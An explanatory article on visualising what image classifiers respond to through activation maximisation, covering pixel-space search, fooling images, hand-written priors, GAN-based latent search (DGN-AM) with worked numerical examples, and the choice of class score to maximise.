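# Using a pretrained GAN to picture what an image classifier responds to

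## Class scores, generators and the search for a preferred image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. One way to find out what in a picture raises the score for one class is to start from an arbitrary image and keep changing it so that the score rises. Changing the pixels directly mostly produces noise. Since 2016, researchers have therefore put an image generator, trained as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or in a similar way, in front of the classifier and adjusted the generator's input instead of the pixels. The weights of both networks stay fixed during the search.

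Much of the early work studied one classifier, CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. It was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, bell peppers and lawn mowers.

### From pixels to logits and probabilities

To a classifier, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. CaffeNet accepts pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and its eight layers turn these into 1,000 numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be negative or positive and has no natural unit; a higher one means more evidence for the class. The softmax formula converts the whole set into probabilities:

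$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes, so that the probabilities add up to one.

A class's softmax probability depends on the logits of all the classes. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a picture the logits 5, 3 and 0. The first class then has a probability of about 0.88. If the second logit falls from 3 to −3 and nothing else changes, the first class's probability rises to about 0.99, although the picture contains no more evidence for that class than before. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) makes the same point about explanations of single photographs: a logit reflects the evidence for or against one class alone, while a softmax probability can drop because another class has become more likely.

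"What the classifier responds to" can mean the photographs that score highest for a class, the particular things in those photographs that produce the score, or any input that raises the score, including pictures no camera would ever take. These readings can give quite different answers for the same classifier. A class can also have several answers, in which case a single image can show at most part of what raises the score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that CaffeNet's "grocery store" score rises for rows of produce, for a scene with a cashier and for a shopfront seen from the car park.

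### Activation maximisation

The idea of looking for a preferred input comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat many images while they recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the computational version to work by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others in 2009. It has the name activation maximisation, and its definition is short:

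$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

The image is $x$, and $a(x)$ is the activation of whatever unit is under study; for a class, this is usually its logit. The formula asks for the image with the highest activation. Nobody can check every image, but a neural network offers something a cat does not: the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, which backpropagation delivers in one backward pass. The search uses it as follows:

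$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

At step $t$ the procedure computes the current activation, works out whether a small increase in each of the 154,587 numbers would raise or lower it, and changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises it. The step size $\epsilon$ controls how large the change is. The procedure stops when the activation passes a chosen threshold or after a fixed number of steps. Training a network uses the same method but changes the weights instead of the images. The problem is not convex, meaning that it can have many separate peaks, so gradient ascent finds a local maximum that may not be the highest.

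Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the method to ImageNet classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from an all-zero image, maximised the logit of a class minus a penalty on large pixel values, and then added back the average training image. The resulting images showed faint but recognisable features such as dog faces and fox ears.

### Why make an image when real ones exist

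An alternative to searching with a generator is to run a large collection of photographs through the classifier and keep those with the highest score for the class. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the GAN-based search under the name DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), argues against relying on such photographs alone. If the top photographs for "lawn mower" all show a mower on grass, they cannot settle whether the grass contributes to the score. If a search that starts from random values and follows only the score ends in a picture with grass in it, there is better reason to think that the classifier has learned to use the grass. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes this as separating the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely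 accompany those causes.

The collected photographs must also resemble the training data, and the person examining the classifier may not know what that data was. Even a large set of photographs is a tiny sample of possible images, so it may not include the most informative ones.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a more recent example of the lawn mower point. It applies activation maximisation to directions in a network's internal activations that are meant to represent concepts such as "boat" or "car". Directions found in the usual way, with a simple classifier, produced synthetic images with more water around the boats and more road around the cars than directions found with the help of segmented images. This background would not have been apparent from a label such as "boat".

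In the best-known test of whether synthetic images help people more than photographs do, photographs helped more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants a set of reference images for one feature map (one channel of a layer's output) and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, against 50% by chance. With photographs, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. The result is solid but limited in scope, because the synthetic images came from a pixel-level method without a GAN, the units lay inside the network and were not class scores, and the questions were themselves about photographs. Someone could predict the response to photographs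 of mowers on grass, for example, without knowing whether the mower or the grass caused the response. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a striking synthetic image is more informative because an optimiser made it.

### What an unconstrained search finds

The objective $x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$ places no condition on $x$, so the search can end at an unrealistic image. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues demonstrates this with CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. The search starts from random pixels and follows the gradient. The final image activates the unit strongly and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained coloured noise. An image that scores high for a class but that people do not recognise as that class is called a fooling image.

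*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term "fooling images". The researchers produced these images with evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images at random and keep the best, and with gradient ascent on pixels. For AlexNet, evolved patterns with regular structure reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence, but mostly with unrecognisable pictures rather than the recognisable ones the researchers had hoped for.

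Training teaches a classifier $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$, but not $p(x)$, how likely that image is to occur. The classifier still divides up the entire space of possible inputs, and the region it assigns to "bell pepper" can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of peppers occupy. A search that follows only the class score can therefore leave that part. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they were trained on. Olah and colleagues suggest that the noise is so fine-grained because layers that skip or pool pixels leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they do not consider the question settled.

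Newer architectures have not removed the problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet, closely matched the old figures, and then tested two later classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much cruder algorithm, which starts with a black canvas, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the classifier's confidence. It reached a median confidence of 98% on ResNet-50 after altering 1.25% of the pixels, and over 99% on ViT-B/16 after altering 3.62%. Retraining ResNet-50 with fooling images as an extra class nearly stopped one of the older attacks, but the cruder algorithm still succeeded when it had more attempts.

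A fooling image is a correct answer in a narrow sense, because the classifier does respond to it, and this should matter to anyone worried about attacks. But it reveals little about why a photograph of a pepper gets a high score, which is normally what the person running the search wants to know.

### Priors written by hand

The remedy is to add a preference for images that look natural. Such a preference is a prior: it makes some images more likely than others before the classifier has any say. In the simplest form it enters as a penalty $R(x)$, and the search becomes

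$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Between 2013 and 2016 researchers wrote many such priors by hand. The penalty in the 2013 work of Simonyan and colleagues was the sum of squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. Jason Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly at every step. Blur removes the fine noise but takes sharp edges with it, so Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels:

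$$R_{TV}(x) \propto \sum_{u,v} \Big( (x_{v,u+1} - x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u} - x_{v,u})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this favours flat patches with crisp borders, but it also left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. They settled on $\beta = 2$, which removes the spikes but adds some blur. They also added jitter, an idea from Google's 2015 "inceptionism" work. Before each step, the procedure shifts the image by a few random pixels, so a pattern persists only if it keeps the score high in slightly different positions. The shifts produced larger and crisper shapes.

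Other priors affected the layout of the picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each, and started the search from that blurry mean image. For bell peppers, one start produced a single red pepper and another produced green peppers on the plant, whereas earlier methods had combined all the colours in one image. They also tried updating pixels near the centre more often than those at the edge. Mean-image starts work, but they require the training photographs, and one reason to synthesise images is to avoid needing them.

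These methods are still in everyday use. *SALVE* (2025), a study of features inside image networks, combines penalties on large pixel values and total variation with random shifts, scalings and rotations.

The hand-written priors did not fix global structure. They govern how a pixel relates to its neighbours, and the resulting images are convincing in patches, such as a stretch of shiny green skin, an eye or an ostrich head. The patches repeat across the frame without joining up, so an image can contain several ostrich heads but no complete ostrich. This is partly because the gradient favours both strengthening the ostrich already in the image and starting another elsewhere, without distinguishing between them. Extra copies can also raise the classifier's confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from their evolved images in 2014, the confidence often fell,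 if only slightly.

They concluded that classifiers tend to learn parts and textures more than whole objects. Two years later, with better priors and more coherent pictures, the same three researchers argued that classifiers also encode global structure, detail and context. The network was much the same, but the new prior changed what it appeared to have learned. The later images show that coherent pictures can score highly, which the earlier, fragmented images could not have ruled out, but they do not show that the classifier needs the coherence.

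### A generator's output as a prior

A GAN offers a way to learn the prior from photographs instead of writing it by hand. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design, which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ receives a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image, either a real one or one of the generator's, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts $D$ to tell the two kinds apart and $G$ to make $D$ fail, which amounts to the game

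$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random codes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that in the ideal case, with unlimited capacity, the game ends when the generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ can do no better than answer one half. Real networks come without that guarantee, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and a generator can collapse, sending many different codes to nearly the same image.

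After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator can be used unchanged to draw images. It is useful as a prior because it can produce only a thin slice of the space of all images, and training has pushed that slice towards photographs and away from static. The set of all codes it accepts is its latent space. The DGN-AM generator, for example, takes codes of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the 154,587 in one of CaffeNet's input pictures, so almost all conceivable pixel patterns are beyond its reach. A search for a code $z$ that makes $a(G(z))$ large therefore can't reach most of the fooling images that a search over pixels can end up with. Changing one number in the code also alters many pixels together, which makes it easier to build one whole pepper than when every pixel changes separately.

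The DGN-AM generator is not strictly a pure GAN, because it was trained both against a discriminator and to rebuild photographs from CaffeNet's internal features. That training did not specify how likely each code should be, so Nguyen and colleagues call such networks close to, but not true, generative models. The search is still limited to images the generator can produce.

Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a scale from no prior, where the search finds adversarial noise, to the strongest possible prior, where it can only return photographs from a dataset. A generator restricts the search to images it can produce, which puts it near the photographic end. These are the most realistic of the synthetic images, but they also make it hardest to tell which features come from the classifier and which from the generator. If the generator learned from photographs of mowers on lawns, for example,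 it may be the source of the grass in an image of a mower.

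## How the latent search works, step by step

A search over codes is still gradient ascent, but the gradient is computed through the generator as well as the classifier. The classifier determines how each pixel affects the class score, and the generator determines which pixel changes a new code can produce. The procedure updates only the code.

### One iteration

In DGN-AM, each iteration starts from the current code $z_t$, which is random at the beginning of the search. The generator turns this code into an image, $x_t = G(z_t)$. The classifier then computes 1,000 logits for the image, and the procedure keeps only $S_c(x_t)$, the logit of the class under study.

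Backpropagation then runs in the opposite direction. Going back through the classifier, it gives the pixel derivatives, which is where a pixel search would stop. The latent search leaves the image alone and continues back through the generator until it has one derivative for each of the 4,096 numbers in the code. The chain rule gives the derivative for the $j$-th of them:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_j}$$

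The factor $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ comes from the classifier and measures how pixel value $i$ affects the score. The factor $\partial x_i / \partial z_j$ comes from the generator and measures how code number $j$ affects that pixel value. The sum runs over the whole picture because one code number usually alters many pixels. If the effects of those changes on the score cancel out, the derivative for that code number is zero and the score contributes nothing to its update.

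For the whole code, the same rule reads

$$\nabla_z S_c(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x S_c(x) \Big|_{x = G(z)}$$

where $J_G(z)$, the Jacobian of the generator, is a table with a row for every pixel value and a column for every code number. For DGN-AM this table would have about 633 million entries. Backpropagation never writes it out, because it computes the product on the right directly, layer by layer. As Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, point out, one forward and one backward pass through the two networks are enough for a step.

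In pseudocode, with a penalty on long codes and a limit on each code number, the search looks like this:

```
z = random starting code
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    x   = G(z)                        # code to image
    s   = S_c(x)                      # image to one class score
    g_x = gradient of s at x          # back through the classifier
    g_z = transpose(J_G(z)) * g_x     # back through the generator
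    z   = z + step * (g_z - decay * z)
    z   = clip(z, lower, upper)
return G(z)
```

Each pass generates a new image from the updated code instead of editing the previous image. Successive images look alike only because their codes are close together.

KamitaniLab's *CNN preferred image (cnnpref)* (2018), a public reimplementation, follows this loop using gradient descent on the negative score, which is equivalent to gradient ascent on the score. It also offers L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. According to its instructions, users have to add a line to each network's description to force backpropagation to continue to the input. Otherwise the software may stop early, because ordinary training needs derivatives only for the weights.

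The loop needs access to the inside of the classifier. If only the scores are available, a search can still move through the latent space by trial and error. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a method that does this by pairing a generator with a genetic algorithm. It was built for neurons in the macaque visual cortex, where no gradient can be computed.

### An example with three pixels

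A very small case shows what the extra network does to the gradient. Suppose an image has only three pixels and the class score is

$$S(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$$

The generator takes a code of two numbers and uses the first of them twice:

$$G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, z_1, z_2)$$

Since the score is linear, its gradient with respect to the pixels is $(3, -2, 1)$ everywhere. A pixel search that starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 reaches the image $(3, -2, 1)$, which scores $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$. The generator cannot produce this image, because the first two pixels of its outputs are always equal.

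The latent search sends the same pixel gradient back through the generator:

$$J_G^{\top} \nabla_x S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 3 and the −2 both belong to $z_1$, so they partly cancel. Substituting the generator into the score gives the same answer, since $3z_1 - 2z_1 + z_2 = z_1 + z_2$. Without a penalty this would grow for ever. With the penalty $0.25(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$, the slope in each code number is $1 - 0.5z$, which reaches zero at $z = 2$. Steps of size 1 halve the remaining distance each time:

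| Step | Code | Image | Score | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.875 |
| 3 | (1.75, 1.75) | (1.75, 1.75, 1.75) | 3.5 | 1.969 |
| Limit | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The search ends with three equally bright pixels and a score of 4. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the class is about overall brightness. Rewriting the score shows how wrong that would be:

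$$S(x) = 2.5\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2) + x_3$$

The classifier responds most strongly to $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between the first two pixels, but that difference is zero in every image from this generator. The search therefore can't reveal this response, whatever the starting code, step size or number of steps. With the generator $(z_1, -z_1, z_2)$ and the same penalty, the search would reveal it, ending at the image $(10, -10, 2)$ with a score of 52.

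Real networks are not linear, so the gradient and the Jacobian both change from one code to the next, and the search has to recompute them at every step. A pixel change that the generator cannot make from one code may be possible from another. But the search can reveal a response only if the generator can produce images that differ in the relevant way.

### How DGN-AM's generator learned to draw

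For DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues reused a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had built to reconstruct images from a classifier's internal features, described in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016).

Training involved four networks. The encoder $E$ is CaffeNet cut off at a chosen layer, and it converts a photograph $x_i$ into a code $z_i = E(x_i)$. The generator $G$ tries to rebuild the photograph from the code. A comparator $C$, which is CaffeNet up to its last convolutional stage, extracts features from the original and from the rebuilt picture so that the two can be compared. The fourth network is a discriminator $D$, as in any GAN. The encoder and the comparator stay fixed, while the generator and the discriminator learn. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

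$$L_{img} = \sum_i \lVert G(z_i) - x_i \rVert^2$$

$$L_{feat} = \sum_i \lVert C(G(z_i)) - C(x_i) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{adv} = -\sum_i \log D(G(z_i))$$

The image loss $L_{img}$ compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. Used alone, it produces blurry images, because a code does not fix the exact position of every detail and the safest guess is an average of the possibilities. The first version of the paper uses zebra stripes as an example. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that plain grey has half the error of the correct stripes shifted by one stripe width, though any person would call the shifted stripes the better copy.

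The feature loss $L_{feat}$ changes little under such small shifts, since the comparator's features barely change when an edge moves slightly. But many unnatural pictures have the same features as a natural one, and a generator trained on the image and feature losses without the adversarial loss produced noisy pictures. The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ penalises pictures that the discriminator can recognise as generated. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined it with the image loss alone, they got sharp pictures of the wrong things, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blur keeps both losses low. All three losses together gave the best reconstructions. Leaving out the image loss made little visible difference but made training more sensitive to its settings.

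The weights were 0.01 for the feature loss, 100 for the adversarial loss and 0.000002 for the image loss. The feature and image losses add up errors over many positions in the picture, so they are much larger before weighting, and the adversarial loss's larger weight does not mean it dominated. Training ran for 500,000 to a million steps of 64 images each. Whenever the discriminator's loss fell below a tenth of the generator's adversarial loss, the researchers paused the discriminator's training so that the generator could catch up.

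DGN-AM's default generator takes a code of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit in fc6, the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers. Three fully connected layers in the generator process this code, and their output becomes a 4 by 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Further layers double the grid's width and height six times, producing a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. CaffeNet's input is 227 by 227, so the search has to crop the picture before passing it to the classifier.

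This generator trained only on codes that came from real photographs, whereas the generator of an ordinary GAN trains on random codes. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), a neuroscience study that reused the generator, notes that codes far from those used in training can produce arbitrary combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that resemble no particular object. The study describes this as an advantage because it makes the generator more expressive than a conventional GAN. Someone who wants recognisable objects, however, has reason to keep the code within the range used in training.

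In the main DGN-AM experiments, CaffeNet is the classifier under study, but it also supplied the codes and comparison features used to train the generator. The generator's images are therefore not independent evidence of what CaffeNet has learned, which makes the experiments with other classifiers more important.

### The objective and the limits on the code

With the generator in place, the objective that Nguyen and colleagues maximise is

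$$z^* = \arg\max_z \big( S_c(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert \big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

The penalty favours short codes, meaning codes whose numbers are small overall. The printed formula uses the code's length without squaring it. The *Plug & Play* paper, which introduced the successor method PPGN, describes the same penalty as a decay that multiplies the code by $1 - \lambda$ at every step, which corresponds to a squared length. In the three-pixel example, a squared penalty would eventually outgrow the linear score and stop the search, whereas an unsquared one with a weight of 0.005 never would.

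The penalty may have contributed little. When Nguyen and colleagues reproduced DGN-AM to compare it with PPGN, they set the decay to zero, added a tiny amount of noise and got qualitatively the same images.

The limits on individual code numbers had a larger effect. The researchers ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the encoder and recorded how strongly each of the 4,096 features responded. During the search, they clipped each number in the code to the range from 0 to $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is that feature's standard deviation. A feature with a standard deviation of 2 could go no higher than 6. The lower limit is 0 because this layer of CaffeNet replaces negative values with zero, so no photograph can produce a negative code number.

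Clipping can't raise the highest score the search can reach, and may lower it. If the three-pixel search had an upper limit of 1.5 on each code number, it would end with a score of 3 instead of 4. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping improved the images substantially. They call it a primitive prior. It is primitive because it limits each number separately, so a code can keep all 4,096 numbers within their normal ranges and still combine them in a way that no photograph would produce.

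### Why the fc6 code gave whole objects

Nguyen and colleagues compared codes from four layers of CaffeNet for which Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained generators: the third and fifth convolutional layers, and fc6 and fc7, the first two fully connected layers. Codes from the convolutional layers typically gave fragments repeated across the picture, much like those from the pixel searches with hand-written priors. Codes from the fully connected layers gave far more coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best images.

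The convolutional codes are better for rebuilding a photograph, though, because they preserve more detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured an average pixel error of 43% from the fifth convolutional layer and 55% from fc6, where 100% is no better than returning a random photograph. But in reconstruction the code comes from a real picture, so its parts already fit together, while the latent search has to compose a code from nothing.

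Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that each code number in a convolutional layer describes one patch of the picture, so the search has to adjust the patches separately, and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. In a fully connected layer, each code number depends on the entire picture and can carry information about how many objects there are, how big they are and where they are. The second explanation is that convolutional codes are longer and therefore harder to search.

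The sizes of the layers support the first explanation. The code from the third convolutional layer has 64,896 numbers, almost sixteen times as many as fc6, which could well make it harder to search. But the code from the fifth, after pooling, has only 9,216, a little over twice as many as fc6, and it also produced fragments. An earlier experiment supports the same explanation. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) mixed the codes of two photographs and generated pictures from the results. Mixing codes from the fifth convolutional layer laid one photograph over the other, as in a double exposure, while mixing fc6 codes made one scene change smoothly into the other. They also made random codes by drawing each number separately from its usual range of values. The convolutional codes produced something like abstract art, while the fully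 connected codes produced much more realistic pictures. These generators were trained with only the image loss, so their output was blurrier than DGN-AM's, but the difference between the layers is the same.

Even with fc6, the search did not draw a whole object for some classes. Table lamps came out as single, centred lamps with a base and a shade, but dogs were often just patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the search or the classifier was responsible. They took five classes whose generated images lacked a standard view (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest), moved the photographs that showed one into five new classes, and trained a new classifier on all 1,005 classes. For the new classes, the search drew entire school buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet.

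The method can therefore draw standard views when the training photographs for a class consistently contain them. In the original data, only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs showed standard views, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. The share of standard views doesn't fully explain the results, though. Joysticks usually came out well and cups did not, even though their shares were almost the same, at 19% and 18%.

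A generator that has learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs might simply reproduce one of them. To check, the researchers searched for the training photograph of the same class closest to each synthetic image, comparing first pixels and then the features at each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying.

### The same generator with other classifiers

Training a new generator for every classifier takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the CaffeNet generator worked with unrelated classifiers. The search is the same, except that the new classifier replaces CaffeNet at the end of the chain and its gradient goes back through the CaffeNet generator.

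| Classifier | Training data | Architecture | Quality of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | the generator's own encoder | best |
| AlexNet | MIT Places, 205 types of scene | almost identical to CaffeNet | good |
| Video-frame classifier | UCF-101, 101 human actions | heavily modified CaffeNet | decent, but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22 layers | lower |
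| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 50 layers, with connections that skip layers | lower still |

The most encouraging result came from a classifier trained on the 2.5 million pictures of places in MIT Places. The generator had learned from ImageNet, which consists mainly of pictures of objects. The search still produced recognisable ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, so the generator can evidently recombine what it learned into scenes that are not ImageNet classes.

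The UCF-101 classifier, which labels video clips of people performing actions, differs from CaffeNet in both training data and architecture, so either could explain why its images are less sharp. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 differ from CaffeNet in architecture but were trained on the same photographs, and their images were also worse. Together with the Places result, this suggests that changing the architecture lowers image quality more than changing the data does.

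It is less clear which aspect of the architecture matters. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the generator works better with classifiers that resemble its encoder, or that the gradient might degrade as it passes back through a deeper network. In their 2019 survey, they add that searches on different architectures, especially networks of different depths, often need different settings. A poor image from ResNet-50 may therefore reflect a poorly tuned search. The natural test would have been to train a generator on ResNet-50's own features. In the abstract, Nguyen and colleagues write that the method transfers ["somewhat well"](Nguyen and colleagues) to other architectures.

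The researchers also trained the same architecture, CaffeNet, on 10%, 25% and 100% of ImageNet, which gave accuracies of 20.2%, 31.5% and 57.4% on new photographs. All three networks produced recognisable images, and the one trained on all of ImageNet produced the best. Within one architecture, better images went with a better classifier. This did not hold across architectures, because ResNet-50 is far more accurate than CaffeNet but its images were worse. The quality of the synthetic images is therefore not a reliable way to rank classifiers with different architectures.

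### Settings chosen by eye

All these comparisons of quality rest on human judgement. For each layer's generator, Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. They chose a small number of steps and a step size that shrank during the search. They argued that there is no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is. They also published 120 randomly chosen images alongside the attractive ones, which limited cherry-picking.

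The researchers could not have relied on the class score to choose the settings, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, although they report this in a single sentence and give no coefficient. Of two images from the same search, the one with the higher score is therefore not necessarily easier for a person to recognise. Because the researchers chose the settings by eye for natural-looking results, the natural look of a typical DGN-AM image is partly a product of that choice, and it is weak evidence that the classifier itself requires natural-looking pictures.

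## The score to maximise and the prior on the code

DGN-AM raises a logit and applies a small penalty that, together with clipping, keeps the code within bounds. Later researchers changed both the logit and the penalty. The choice of score controls how much the other classes influence the search, while the prior on the code affects everything in the image that the score does not determine.

### Logit, softmax and log softmax

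For a class $c$, the search can maximise the logit $S_c$, the softmax probability $P_c$ or the logarithm of that probability. Their derivatives with respect to the image are

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

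The logit's derivative involves only class $c$. The derivatives of softmax and log softmax also subtract a weighted average of every class's logit derivative, so a pixel change that raises all the logits equally changes neither score. At any given image, the gradients of these two scores point in the same direction, but the softmax gradient is $P_c$ times as long as the log softmax gradient.

A classifier with two classes shows how much this factor matters. The last three columns give the derivative of each score with respect to the target's logit:

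| Target logit, rival logit | Target's probability | Logit | Softmax | Log softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 7 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.999 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7, 0 | 0.9991 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

A search usually starts in conditions like those in the first row, because a random code rarely produces an image of the target class. There the softmax gradient is about 1,100 times smaller than the log softmax gradient, so a search that maximises the probability hardly moves unless its step size is very large. In the last row the target class already has nearly all the probability, so the softmax and log softmax gradients are both close to zero.

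Researchers disagree about why maximising the probability has given poor images. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit in 2013 because a probability can rise when other classes' scores fall. They also tried maximising the probability, and took the less distinct images as confirmation of their reasoning. In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the tiny gradient may have been responsible. Log softmax offers a partial test, because its gradient subtracts the same terms for other classes as softmax's but lacks the small factor that shrinks it. If those terms were the problem, log softmax should do equally badly, but it worked well in PPGN.

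That result came with a generator and a learned prior, however. In the pixel searches reported in *Feature Visualization*, logits gave the best-looking images, and an equivalent of log softmax seemed no better than the raw probability. According to the paper, a strong generative prior fixes the problem whatever its cause. The cause is still unsettled, but log softmax is a reasonable choice with a generator, and the logit is safer without one.

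Recent work without a GAN still tends to use the logit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) does so for the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the logit as a measurement in federated learning, where several parties train models on their own data without sharing it. For each model, the method searches for a high-scoring input and records the logit after a fixed number of steps. A model that has seen few examples of a class should reach only a low logit for that class.

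### Similar classes and selective objectives

Raising one logit can also raise another. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest and the impala, two similar-looking antelopes. An image made to maximise the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and "hartebeest" is not guaranteed to have the higher score.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that two numbers describe an image: $b$, the amount of antelope body in it, and $h$, the length of the horns. The classifier has three classes with these logits:

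$$S_{\text{impala}} = 5b + h, \qquad S_{\text{hartebeest}} = 5b - h, \qquad S_{\text{mower}} = 0$$

The gradient of the impala logit is $(5, 1)$, so most of each step goes into the body, and the hartebeest logit gains 24 points for every 26 that the impala logit gains. With log softmax, the search starts at $b = h = 0$, where each class has a probability of one third and the gradient is $(5/3, 1)$, so both the body and the horns grow at first. Once there is enough body to rule out the mower, the gradient becomes $(0, 2P_{\text{hartebeest}})$. Only the horns continue to grow, because the body is equally good evidence for both antelopes.

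Maximising the logit therefore shows what the classifier counts as evidence for a class, including evidence shared with similar classes. A selective objective, which rewards the target only for scoring higher than the other classes, increasingly shows what distinguishes the target from them. This helps explain how a classifier separates two kinds of antelope, but it is less useful for explaining why an ordinary photograph of an impala scores highly, since most of that score may come from the body.

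In the DGN-AM experiments, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many classes had nearly interchangeable synthetic images, and compared some of them with the four training photographs that activated each class most. Some differences appeared in both the synthetic images and the photographs. Bullfrogs had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs, and impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than hartebeests. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. When the researchers maximised the softmax probability instead, the images of the two elephants showed distinctive patterns. They called this result preliminary, did not publish the images and could not fully interpret them.

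A selective objective does not have to use probabilities. The max-margin score, which *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) writes as a loss with the signs reversed, is the target's logit minus that of its strongest rival:

$$M_c(x) = S_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} S_j(x)$$

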